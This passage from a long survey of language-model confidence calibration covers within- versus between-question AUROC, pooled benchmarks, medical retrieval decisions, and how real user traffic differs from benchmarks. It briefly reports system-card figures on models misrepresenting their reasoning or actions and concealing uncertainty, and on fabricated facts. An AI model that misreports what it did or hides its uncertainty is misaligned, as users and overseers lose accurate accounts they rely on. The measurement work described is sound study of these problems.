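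The paper also reconstructs one of those classifiers, which makes its prediction after the first four tokens of reasoning. It was tested on a smaller model's 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Its AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, its AUROC averaged 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is chance. A classifier trained to compare attempts at the same problem was also at chance after four tokens and reached only 0.556 after 32.

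The exceptions were three of the 22 problems, where failures were rare and a classifier fitted to the individual problem could identify them from the first tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested four scores based on token probabilities, using five reasoning models on two high-school mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The next table gives the results for the logit gap, averaged over the three tests. The between-question measure, the C-index, is the share of question pairs in which the question the model gets right more often also has the higher average score. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for a useless score.

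| | Within questions (AUROC) | Between questions (C-index) | Between questions, mixed results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |

The between-question figure was higher than the within-question figure in all 60 combinations of model, test and score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 34 of them. Within questions, the scores differed in how well they predicted failure. Two of the four, negative entropy and maximum log probability, were at about chance for every model except the smaller Gemma.

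The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the two measures use different questions. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, can't contribute to the within-question figure, but it makes the between-question task easier. The last column leaves out such questions, which removes about a third of the model-question pairs. The average between-question C-index then falls from 0.740 to 0.666, and for the logit gap its advantage over the within-question figure is no longer statistically clear. The same scores look worse when the extremes of difficulty are left out, as they would with a diagnostic test.

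### Pooling different kinds of question

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects and formats. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. On natural science questions, the model's confidence would barely help a team tell right answers from wrong ones.

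In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) argue against pooling question sets at all. They tested confidence scores for models that accept text, images, audio and video. Their benchmark has four sets of questions: one audio, one visual, and two that combine sound and vision, one with answer options and one without. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on the combined set without answer options to over 80% on the visual set, and most pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the pooled data came from different sets. A score could therefore get a good pooled AUROC just by being higher on the easier sets.

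The table compares two pairs of methods. Semantic volume measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and grounding measures how closely its reasoning matches the images or sounds in the question. In self-probing, the model estimates the probability that its answer is right. The combined score, which the paper proposes, uses several measures of the reasoning.

| Model | Method | Pooled AUROC | Average over the four sets |
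|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Semantic volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Self-probing | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Combined score | 0.650 | 0.660 |

The order reverses in both cases, but the differences in the last column are less than 0.01, so they don't show that grounding or the combined score is better. They do suggest that most of the other two methods' apparent lead came from comparisons between sets.

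Averaging AUROC over the sets also assumes a mix of questions, because it gives the 250 open-ended questions as much weight as the 1,480 visual ones. It leaves out every comparison between answers from different sets. A team that applied one threshold to all four kinds of question would need the score to rank answers correctly across them, so a pooled AUROC would be the right measure for that team if the pool had the same mix as its users' questions.

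Ghinassi and colleagues also sampled six answers to each question and measured agreement as the share that matched the most common answer. When they compared only questions with equal agreement, the AUROC for grounding fell from 0.73 to 0.58 on the visual questions with Gemini. The AUROC for a score of how smoothly the reasoning moves from step to step fell from 0.73 to 0.60 on MiniCPM's open-ended questions. Agreement already accounted for much of what these scores had seemed to detect.

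The result was different for Gemini's audio questions, where agreement predicted failure slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45. Semantic volume had an AUROC of 0.76 among questions with equal agreement, compared with its ordinary AUROC of 0.67. Agreement is only a rough stand-in for difficulty because it also depends on which answer the model favours. These results therefore show what a score adds to agreement, and only roughly what it adds to difficulty.

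### Which comparison a decision needs

Some decisions are about questions and others are about answers.

| Decision | Comparison that matters |
|---|---|
| Which questions to send to a stronger model before answering | Between questions |
| How many answers to generate for each question | Between questions |
| Which of several answers to one question to return | Within a question |
| Whether to release the only answer to each question | Between answers to different questions, in the users' mix |

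Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for calibration. Response calibration, the usual kind, compares the score with whether one particular answer is right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of answers that would be right if the model answered the same question over and over. They prove that, for scores assigned to questions,

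capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average variance of correctness.

The variance for a question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting it right. Suppose the easy and hard questions above have scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The response Brier score and the variance are then both 0.09, so the capability Brier score is zero. The scores match the model's chance of getting each question right, but any information that separated the nine right answers to an easy question from the one wrong answer could still improve them as predictions of individual answers.

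Knowing whether one answer is right can be a poor guide to capability. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of four attempts will be right 94% of the time. But someone who judged the model's ability from a single attempt would predict either 0% or 100%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues used the known correctness of one answer to predict whether Qwen3-8B would succeed within a given number of attempts. The mean squared error grew from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. The error of a classifier trained to predict capability fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

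A system can also use both kinds of information. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, the start of a response gave a good indication of how hard the question was, while the weaker signs that a particular response was right came mostly near the end. The paper therefore uses scores from the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and scores from the last 500 to weight their votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% and used 82% fewer tokens. Varying the number of responses accounted for the entire reduction in tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Weighting the votes then raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

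### Medical questions at three levels

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of failure prediction to decide when a medical question-answering system should look up documents and add them to the prompt. Irrelevant documents can mislead a model and searching takes time, so a system may search only when the model's confidence is low. The study's main model was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and its confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answer options. The study used three sets of 500 questions each.

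| | US licensing exam (MedQA) | Health and biology (MMLU-Pro) | Specialist (MedXpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 4 | 3 to 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy without documents | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy with documents | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well on the two standard question sets, where retrieving documents made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most, confidence did no better than chance. The researchers tried five ways of correcting the scores, including reweighting, and the best reached 0.507. They conclude that systems should always retrieve documents unless someone has checked the confidence scores on the kind of question being asked.

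The fall in AUROC is too large to be sampling error. With 74 right answers out of 500, a useless score would usually have an AUROC between about 0.43 and 0.57, so a true value near 0.78 is very unlikely. The paper's claim that several confidence scores were actively misleading is much less certain, because it relies on a smaller sample of 200 specialist questions, with only about 30 right answers. The paper also gives inconsistent AUROCs for the same probability gap: 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of three scores and 0.391 in the sample of 200.

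Lucky guesses can explain part of the fall. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. To get 14.8% right with ten options, it would need to know only about 5% of the answers, and nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No confidence score could separate these from unlucky guesses, so even a score that perfectly identified the questions the model knew would have an AUROC of about 0.68. On the licensing exam, with four options and 72% accuracy, the maximum would be about 0.94. The best possible AUROC would therefore have fallen considerably even if the model had been equally good at recognising what it knew. The observed 0.506 is still well below 0.68, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

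The study repeated the test on five larger models, using stated confidence and 200 questions from each set. Each cell gives accuracy without documents, then AUROC.

| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
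| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

The pattern holds for three of the five models, not all five as She and colleagues say. The stated confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was close to useless on the standard sets too, so it had little room to get worse. For the other three, guessing explains less than it did for the first model, because they got more of the specialist questions right. Under the same simplified assumption, their ceilings would be 0.88 or higher.

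The figures for the easier sets are also imprecise. Qwen3.7-Plus got only 11 of the 200 licensing questions wrong, so moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.09. The three sets also differ in subject and number of options as well as difficulty, so the study can't show which of these caused the fall.

AUROC also doesn't show whether confidence-based retrieval would fail in practice. If confidence was much lower overall on the specialist questions, a threshold chosen on the licensing exam would have triggered retrieval for nearly all of them, which was the best policy.

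### The AUROC to expect from a new mix

Medical statisticians can tell how much of a change in AUROC, which they call the c-statistic, comes from the patients. They compare the value observed in a new population with the value they would expect there if the model's predictions were all correct. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed this benchmark, and Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg tested it in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016).

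To calculate the model-based c-statistic, the researcher first applies the model to each patient in the new population to get a predicted risk. The researcher then simulates an outcome for each patient from that risk, so that a patient with a risk of 30% has the disease in 30% of simulations. The model-based c-statistic is the AUROC of the predictions against the simulated outcomes, averaged over at least 100 repetitions. If the observed AUROC is close to this average, the change in patients explains the change in AUROC. If the observed AUROC is lower, the model fits the new patients badly.

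Nieboer and colleagues showed in simulations why both the observed AUROC and the AUROC expected from a correct model are needed. In one simulation, the new patients were more alike than the original ones, and the model was still correct. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the expected value was also about 0.88. In another, the new patients were more varied and the predictor had a weaker effect than the model assumed. AUROC stayed at 0.92, but a correct model would have reached 0.96.

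A model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. In 14 other studies, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In one of these, the AUROC was 0.68 and the value expected for that study's patients was 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 came mainly from the mix of patients. In another, the AUROC was 0.69 but the expected value was 0.77, so the shortfall came from the model.

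The same method would work for a language model's confidence scores. With a single score per answer, no simulation is necessary, because the earlier formula gives the expected AUROC if one puts the scores in place of the true probabilities:

expected AUROC = ½ + (average gap between two random scores) ÷ (4 × mean score × (1 − mean score)).

A team could calculate the predicted value from users' questions and would need graded answers only for the observed value. For the easy and hard questions with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula predicts the fall from 0.90 to 0.74 exactly.

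That prediction works because those scores are right for each kind of question. The score in the earlier section on calibration curves, which was either 0.8 or 0.6, was calibrated only on a balanced benchmark. When the share of easy questions drops from 50% to 10%, its AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.54, but the expected AUROC falls only to 0.59. A statistician would attribute the remaining 0.05 to the model, although only the mix of questions has changed. The comparison can therefore account for a change in mix only as far as the scores reflect it. A gap between the actual and expected AUROC is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

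### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Operators mostly care about the share of released answers that are wrong, often called the risk at a threshold. This can change a great deal even when AUROC does not. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the population. Then

errors among accepted answers = 0.2 × error rate ÷ (0.2 × error rate + 0.8 × accuracy).

| Overall accuracy | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers |
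|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |

This is a pure label shift, so AUROC is the same in every row. The threshold always divides the odds of an error by four, so the error rate among released answers depends on the odds before filtering. A team that measured a 2.7% error rate among released answers on an easy benchmark could find that half of its released answers are wrong on a hard set of questions, with no change in AUROC.

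AUROC can also fall while the risk at a fixed threshold stays the same. Suppose the system releases only the answers with a score of 1 in the populations with 50%, 90% and 99% easy questions. These are all answers to easy questions, so 10% of them are wrong in every population. From the first population to the last, coverage rises from 50% to 99% and AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.54. The fall in AUROC reflects a real change, because a smaller share of the errors score below the threshold.

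Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. They plot the accuracy of the accepted answers (or the error rate, for a risk–coverage curve) as the system rejects more answers, and report the area under the curve. This area depends heavily on overall accuracy. If a confidence score is unrelated to correctness, accuracy stays the same at every level of rejection, so the area under the accuracy curve is about equal to overall accuracy. Ghinassi and colleagues report an area of this kind alongside AUROC. When they asked each model to choose one of five confidence levels, Gemini had a pooled AUROC of 0.53 and an area of 0.72, while MiniCPM had a pooled AUROC of 0.64 and an area of 0.63. Gemini's confidence was barely better than chance, so its area was presumably larger because it got more of the questions right.

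## How real traffic differs from benchmark questions

The error rate among released answers depends on the questions users ask, so a team needs to know how these differ from the benchmark's. Outsiders' evidence comes mainly from conversations that some users have agreed to make public, some figures that developers publish about their private traffic, and a few companies' descriptions of the requests their own systems receive. Predicting calibration in use would require users' questions, the model's confidence in each answer, and a judgment of whether each answer was right, but no public source seems to combine all three.

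### What people ask

WildChat is a public set of a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 67% contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which has no right answer and so cannot count towards calibration.

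OpenAI and Anthropic have also published studies that sort conversations by topic or task. Few such studies label how hard each question was or whether the model answered it correctly, and topic is a poor substitute for either. For example, health questions could make up the same share of a benchmark and of real traffic but still differ in difficulty, if the benchmark took them from a licensing exam and users mostly asked about common colds.

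Many requests also have no answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model, lists writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. A benchmark of short factual questions includes nothing like a request to improve a cover letter, and it is not obvious what a confidence of 0.8 in the improved letter would mean.

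Traffic inside a company can look very different. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a corporate platform that serves more than 200 internal applications, mainly in Russian. The paper's model handles 116 million requests a month, about half of the platform's traffic. Classification and information extraction make up roughly 63% of the traffic, and about 12% of requests give the model tools to call. Most requests come from templates, in which an application inserts a few details into a fixed prompt.

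Calibration on such a platform could depend heavily on a few templates. It could also change quickly, because teams create and retire many of the smaller applications before they get enough traffic to compare models reliably in live use.

Templates also make it hard to build a representative test set. A random sample preserves each application's share of requests but contains many near-duplicates. Choosing the most varied prompts avoids the near-duplicates but distorts the shares. Tsymboi and colleagues measured this distortion with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance from real traffic was 0.001 for the random sample and 0.683 for a sample chosen for variety. As a compromise, they sampled from each template in proportion to the square root of its number of requests, which gave a distance of 0.281.

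A benchmark made entirely of real requests can still have the wrong mix of cases. Suppose one template accounts for 10,000 requests and another for 100, and the model gets 95% of the first kind right and 60% of the second. Its accuracy on the traffic is 94.7%. The square-root rule, which samples each template in proportion to the square root of its request count, reduces the ratio between them from 100:1 to 10:1, so accuracy on the test set would be 91.8%.

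Unlike most collections of conversations, the data from this platform includes reference answers. For the classification and extraction requests in their test set, Tsymboi and colleagues had another model write the answers and human annotators check them. The annotators accepted 97.7% of the classification answers and 85.2% of the extraction answers unchanged. These answers, together with a confidence score for each request, would be enough to plot a calibration curve for the most common kinds of work on the platform.

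### Safety benchmarks and ordinary queries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the text of benchmark prompts with that of real queries. The benchmark prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that developers use to test whether models refuse. The 9,089 real queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. Average similarity, measured by shared words, was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between the benchmark prompts and the real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

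Harmful requests unsurprisingly resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary queries. The comparison would be more informative if it included a third figure, the average similarity among real queries. People ask about so many subjects that even two random samples of the same traffic would probably have low similarity.

Kaur's further conclusion that the two benchmarks partly duplicate each other is doubtful. On two other measures, which compare the distance between whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

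Kaur also cautions that the real queries represent ordinary use, while the benchmarks' designers wanted to imitate attackers. AdvBench could therefore be far from ordinary traffic but close to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. The comparison also covers only the wording of prompts, so it doesn't show how hard the questions are or how confident models are in answering them.

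Kaur's more general argument applies to any benchmark. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 independent prompts, one can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful responses to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. But this puts no limit on the rate in real use without some assumption that links the benchmark to that use. The model might fail on a kind of request that is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up most of the traffic. A calibration curve measured on a benchmark has the same limitation.

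### How prompts change over time

A benchmark that matched users' questions when it was built may not match them a year later. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shifts in users' prompts in WildChat. They took the first message of each English conversation and divided these prompts by period (12 in all), by user group (based on when users first appeared and how much they used the service), and by place.

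MAUVE measures how similar two sets of text are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of the whole collection of prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average.

Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether the changes affected performance. They trained small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one part of the data and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a second model and judged which were better. The second model had the same base model, but its training data included the part the test prompts came from.

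| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model wins | Matched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 37% | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 2% | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 1% | 88% |

The paper's abstract describes these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". That figure averages the last column, so it is the share of comparisons the mismatched model lost, not a 73% drop in performance. For changes over time alone, the mismatched model lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, a modest disadvantage.

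The results for user groups are harder to explain, because prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model almost never outperformed the matched one. One reason may be that in the comparisons over time, both models had trained on prompts from the same earlier periods. Another may be that heavy users often reuse templates, so the matched model could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, even though Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts themselves out of the training data.

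The researchers also read 90 pairs of representative prompts. The later prompts tended to be longer and to give explicit format instructions, while the earlier ones were more casual and exploratory. Such changes could make requests harder or easier for a given model. The study measured answer quality rather than confidence, so the effect of these changes on calibration is unknown.

Drift also affects developers' own figures. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often the new model would misbehave by having it respond to recent conversations originally held with an older model. OpenAI warns that the estimates reflect a particular time, because both the traffic and the company's methods of processing and grading it change.

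### Factual errors in production and on a benchmark

OpenAI has published error rates for the same models on production prompts and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. The figures are from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The production rates come from an OpenAI chart. In the table, gpt-5-thinking and o3 are reasoning models, and the other two answer more quickly.

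| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production: claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Production: responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| SimpleQA: questions answered wrongly | 40% | 46% | 47% | 52% |

For gpt-5-thinking, the error rate on SimpleQA was about nine times the rate for claims in production. But the two settings differ in much more than their questions, since the models could search the web when answering the production prompts but not SimpleQA.

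SimpleQA also counts questions, each with one short answer, while the first row of the table counts individual claims. The responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims each, so if errors occurred independently in 4.5% of claims, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The second row is much lower than 29% because it counts only major errors.

Grading is also less certain in production. SimpleQA has an answer key, but for the production prompts, a language model with web access picked out the claims and checked them. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more of the errors than the humans did. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% error rate being measured.

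The two tests also show different amounts of improvement between models. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate fell by 13% on SimpleQA, but the share of production responses with a major error fell by 78%. o3 and gpt-5-main did about equally well on SimpleQA, but in production o3 made major errors almost twice as often as gpt-5-main.

Web search probably explains only part of this. OpenAI also tested models on prompts from two public benchmarks that require long factual answers, such as biographies. Even without search, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, so the kind of question seems to matter too. Each SimpleQA question is about one obscure fact, while a model writing a long answer has more choice about which facts to include.

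Later system cards offer less to compare. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports error rates below 1% with search in five areas, including law, finance and current events, but its section on factual errors has no short-answer benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production, so these rates can't replace the earlier production figures.

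The GPT-5.2 card shows a sharper disagreement between tests and traffic. It reports how often a model's response misrepresented its reasoning or what it had done. OpenAI calls this deception, and it includes stating a final answer with more confidence than the model's reasoning supports.

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Coding tasks designed to elicit deception | 17.6% | 25.6% |
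| Questions about a missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

The newer model did much better in production but worse on both constructed tests. In some of the image questions, for instance, the model was told to reply only with an integer, so it could not point out that there was no image. Such requests are presumably rare in ordinary use. Someone who had only the two constructed tests would have concluded that the newer model was more deceptive.

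### Public conversations as a substitute for private ones

Outside researchers can't sample a developer's traffic, so they need to know whether a public collection can take its place. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could check because they had access to both. They removed the final reply from each of their 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new ones. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, graded all the replies for 19 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as producing hateful content or inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

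The WildChat rates were informative but imprecise. For 95% of the predictions, the production rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. That margin is wide, but it is small compared with the range of the behaviours' rates, which ran from very rare to fairly common and differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. The WildChat rates also partly indicated which models were more prone to a given behaviour, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 between the models' order on WildChat and in production. These results are better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old.

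The predictions were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, where a model uses tools or carries out a task in many steps. The average error, as a multiple of the true rate, was about 37 times as large for these six as for the others. A few extreme errors probably account for most of that difference, because the six behaviours make up nearly a third of the predictions, but only 5% of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11.

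Two of the six behaviours, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty, are the ones on the list most closely related to confidence. For concealed uncertainty, the error grew by a further factor of about three when the grading model had no access to the tested model's reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see either. WildChat therefore seems least reliable for these two behaviours.

Even a developer's own sample covers only part of its traffic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sampled conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. If people opt out when doing sensitive or professional work, the sample will underrepresent that work.

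### Routing, search and retries

Developers also influence which questions each model receives through product design. At its launch, GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as asking the model to think hard. After users reached a usage limit, smaller versions of each model answered their questions.

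A router that sends hard questions to a reasoning model is like a family doctor who refers difficult cases to a hospital. In the French study of cervical smears, abnormal tissue was far more common among referred women than among those at routine screening. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 questions are easy and 200 are hard, and the router sends 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones to the reasoning model. The reasoning model would get 260 questions, 69% of them hard, and the fast model would get the other 740, fewer than 3% of them hard.

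This would give the two models different calibration curves. For simplicity, we can assume that both models have the accuracy and scores from the earlier example, which were perfectly calibrated on a balanced benchmark, and that the router's mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the scores. At a score of 0.8, the reasoning model would then be right 73% of the time and the fast model 90%.

OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models and how often answers are correct. Each update could also change the mix of questions each model receives, even if users ask the same things. Because of routing, production error rates measured before launch may not match the rates afterward. If OpenAI tested both models on the same general sample, the reasoning model would receive harder questions in use than in the test.

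Web search changes how hard the questions are. It is on by default in ChatGPT, but many requests that developers send through OpenAI's API don't use it. With search, a model may easily answer a question about yesterday's election that it couldn't answer otherwise. Search mainly helps with facts that are easy to look up, so the remaining errors will tend to be of other kinds, such as mistakes in reasoning or reliance on a bad source. A calibration curve measured without search may therefore not apply when the model can search.

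Users also ask again when an answer fails, which gives difficult questions extra weight in real traffic. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Users notice half of the 100 wrong answers and ask those 50 questions again, and the model gets 20 of them right. The log now contains 1,050 answers, of which 87.6% are right, compared with 90% of first attempts.

When GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyberattacks block a harmless request, ChatGPT offers the user an easy way to retry with a less capable model. The less capable model therefore receives extra requests on sensitive technical subjects, and a benchmark built for its original users would underrepresent these requests.

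### What developers have not published

Developers don't seem to have published calibration curves for their production traffic, the distribution of confidence scores in use, the share of questions that a router sends to each model, or how often users retry. An overall error rate, like those in the GPT-5 system card, can't substitute for a calibration curve, because many different curves are consistent with the same rate.

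The closest published figures are on concealed uncertainty. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal its uncertainty about 10% less often in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5. A grading model detects this behaviour by comparing the final answer with the reasoning that led to it, whereas measuring calibration means comparing the model's confidence with how often it is correct. Suppose a model presents 100 answers as certain, with no doubts in its reasoning, and 20 are wrong. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though it concealed no uncertainty.

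OpenAI also couldn't produce a calibration curve for real use just by releasing existing records, because ChatGPT's ordinary replies don't come with a confidence score and many contain several claims. It would have to decide what counts as one answer, obtain a score for each, and grade enough answers at every confidence level to plot the curve.

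## When the same confidence score means something different

Suppose a team grades a sample of answers to its users' questions and finds that answers with a confidence score of 0.8 are right less often than on the benchmark. Users may be asking a different mix of questions, while the model does as well as before on each kind. There may also be a conditional shift, meaning that the relation between score and correctness has changed for questions of the same kind.

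Medical statisticians make the same distinction between a change in case mix, meaning the mix of patients, and wrong coefficients, the weights that a risk model gives to predictors such as age. When Nieboer and colleagues changed only the case mix in a simulation, patients with a predicted risk of 95% still had an actual risk of about 95%. In another simulation, the predictor's true coefficient had fallen from 3 to 2, and the same prediction corresponded to an actual risk of about 88%, whatever the case mix.

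AUROC alone isn't enough to tell whether the mix of patients has changed or the model's coefficient is wrong. Nieboer and colleagues tried a published test that compares AUROCs to decide whether a model is safe to use in a new population. The test gave a warning in 18% to 39% of samples when only the mix had changed, but in 1% to 3% when the coefficient was wrong, because a wider range of patients hid the error. They recommend also refitting the model to the new patients, which shows how well the same predictors could do there. In the brain-injury study where the original model had an AUROC of 0.69 against an expected 0.77, refitting raised it to 0.73.

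### What reweighting can repair

In the earlier example, the model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. Its accuracy at a score of 0.8 fell from 80% on the balanced benchmark to 60% when only 10% of users' questions were easy. A team that knows what share of users' questions are easy can calculate the 60% without grading any of the model's answers to users. It gives each benchmark answer to an easy question a weight of 0.2 and each answer to a hard one a weight of 1.8.

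Now suppose the model also gets only 30% of users' hard questions right at that score, perhaps because it can't search the web as it could on the benchmark. Accuracy in use is then 45%, but reweighting still gives 60%. No other weights would give 45%, since any weighted average of 90% and 50% lies between them. The benchmark contains no information about the new rate, so the team has to grade new answers and recalibrate on them. Reweighting also fails if users ask kinds of questions that the benchmark lacks.

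### The prompt used to measure confidence

The clearest evidence that the relation between confidence and accuracy can change comes from experiments that keep the questions, answers and grades fixed, so that the mix of cases can't change. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. A prompt first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then measured the average token probability of that same answer after different prompts.

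| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The mean confidence score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. Average ECE was 0.31 in both cases, so it would not have shown the change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

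A recalibration map fitted with one prompt also failed with the other. The researchers used isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. Applying the other prompt's map raised the average Brier score from 0.20 to about 0.32 for the question alone, and from 0.17 to about 0.32 for the original prompt. Stating 50% confidence for every answer would have given 0.25.

Few systems would generate an answer with one prompt and then score it after the bare question. The change from the second row of the table to the third is closer to the edits developers make, and it still raised the mean score by 17 percentage points. Some of that rise occurs because a model tends to give an answer a higher probability under the prompt that produced it. The effect was smaller for multiple-choice questions, where changing the prompt moved ECE by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. A team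 should still remeasure calibration after rewriting a prompt, even if its users' questions haven't changed.

### Attributing the answer to the user

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, as a stated percentage, and as a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". They later repeated the test on GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

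| | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with answer options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU with options | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for the six open models in the top right cell. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

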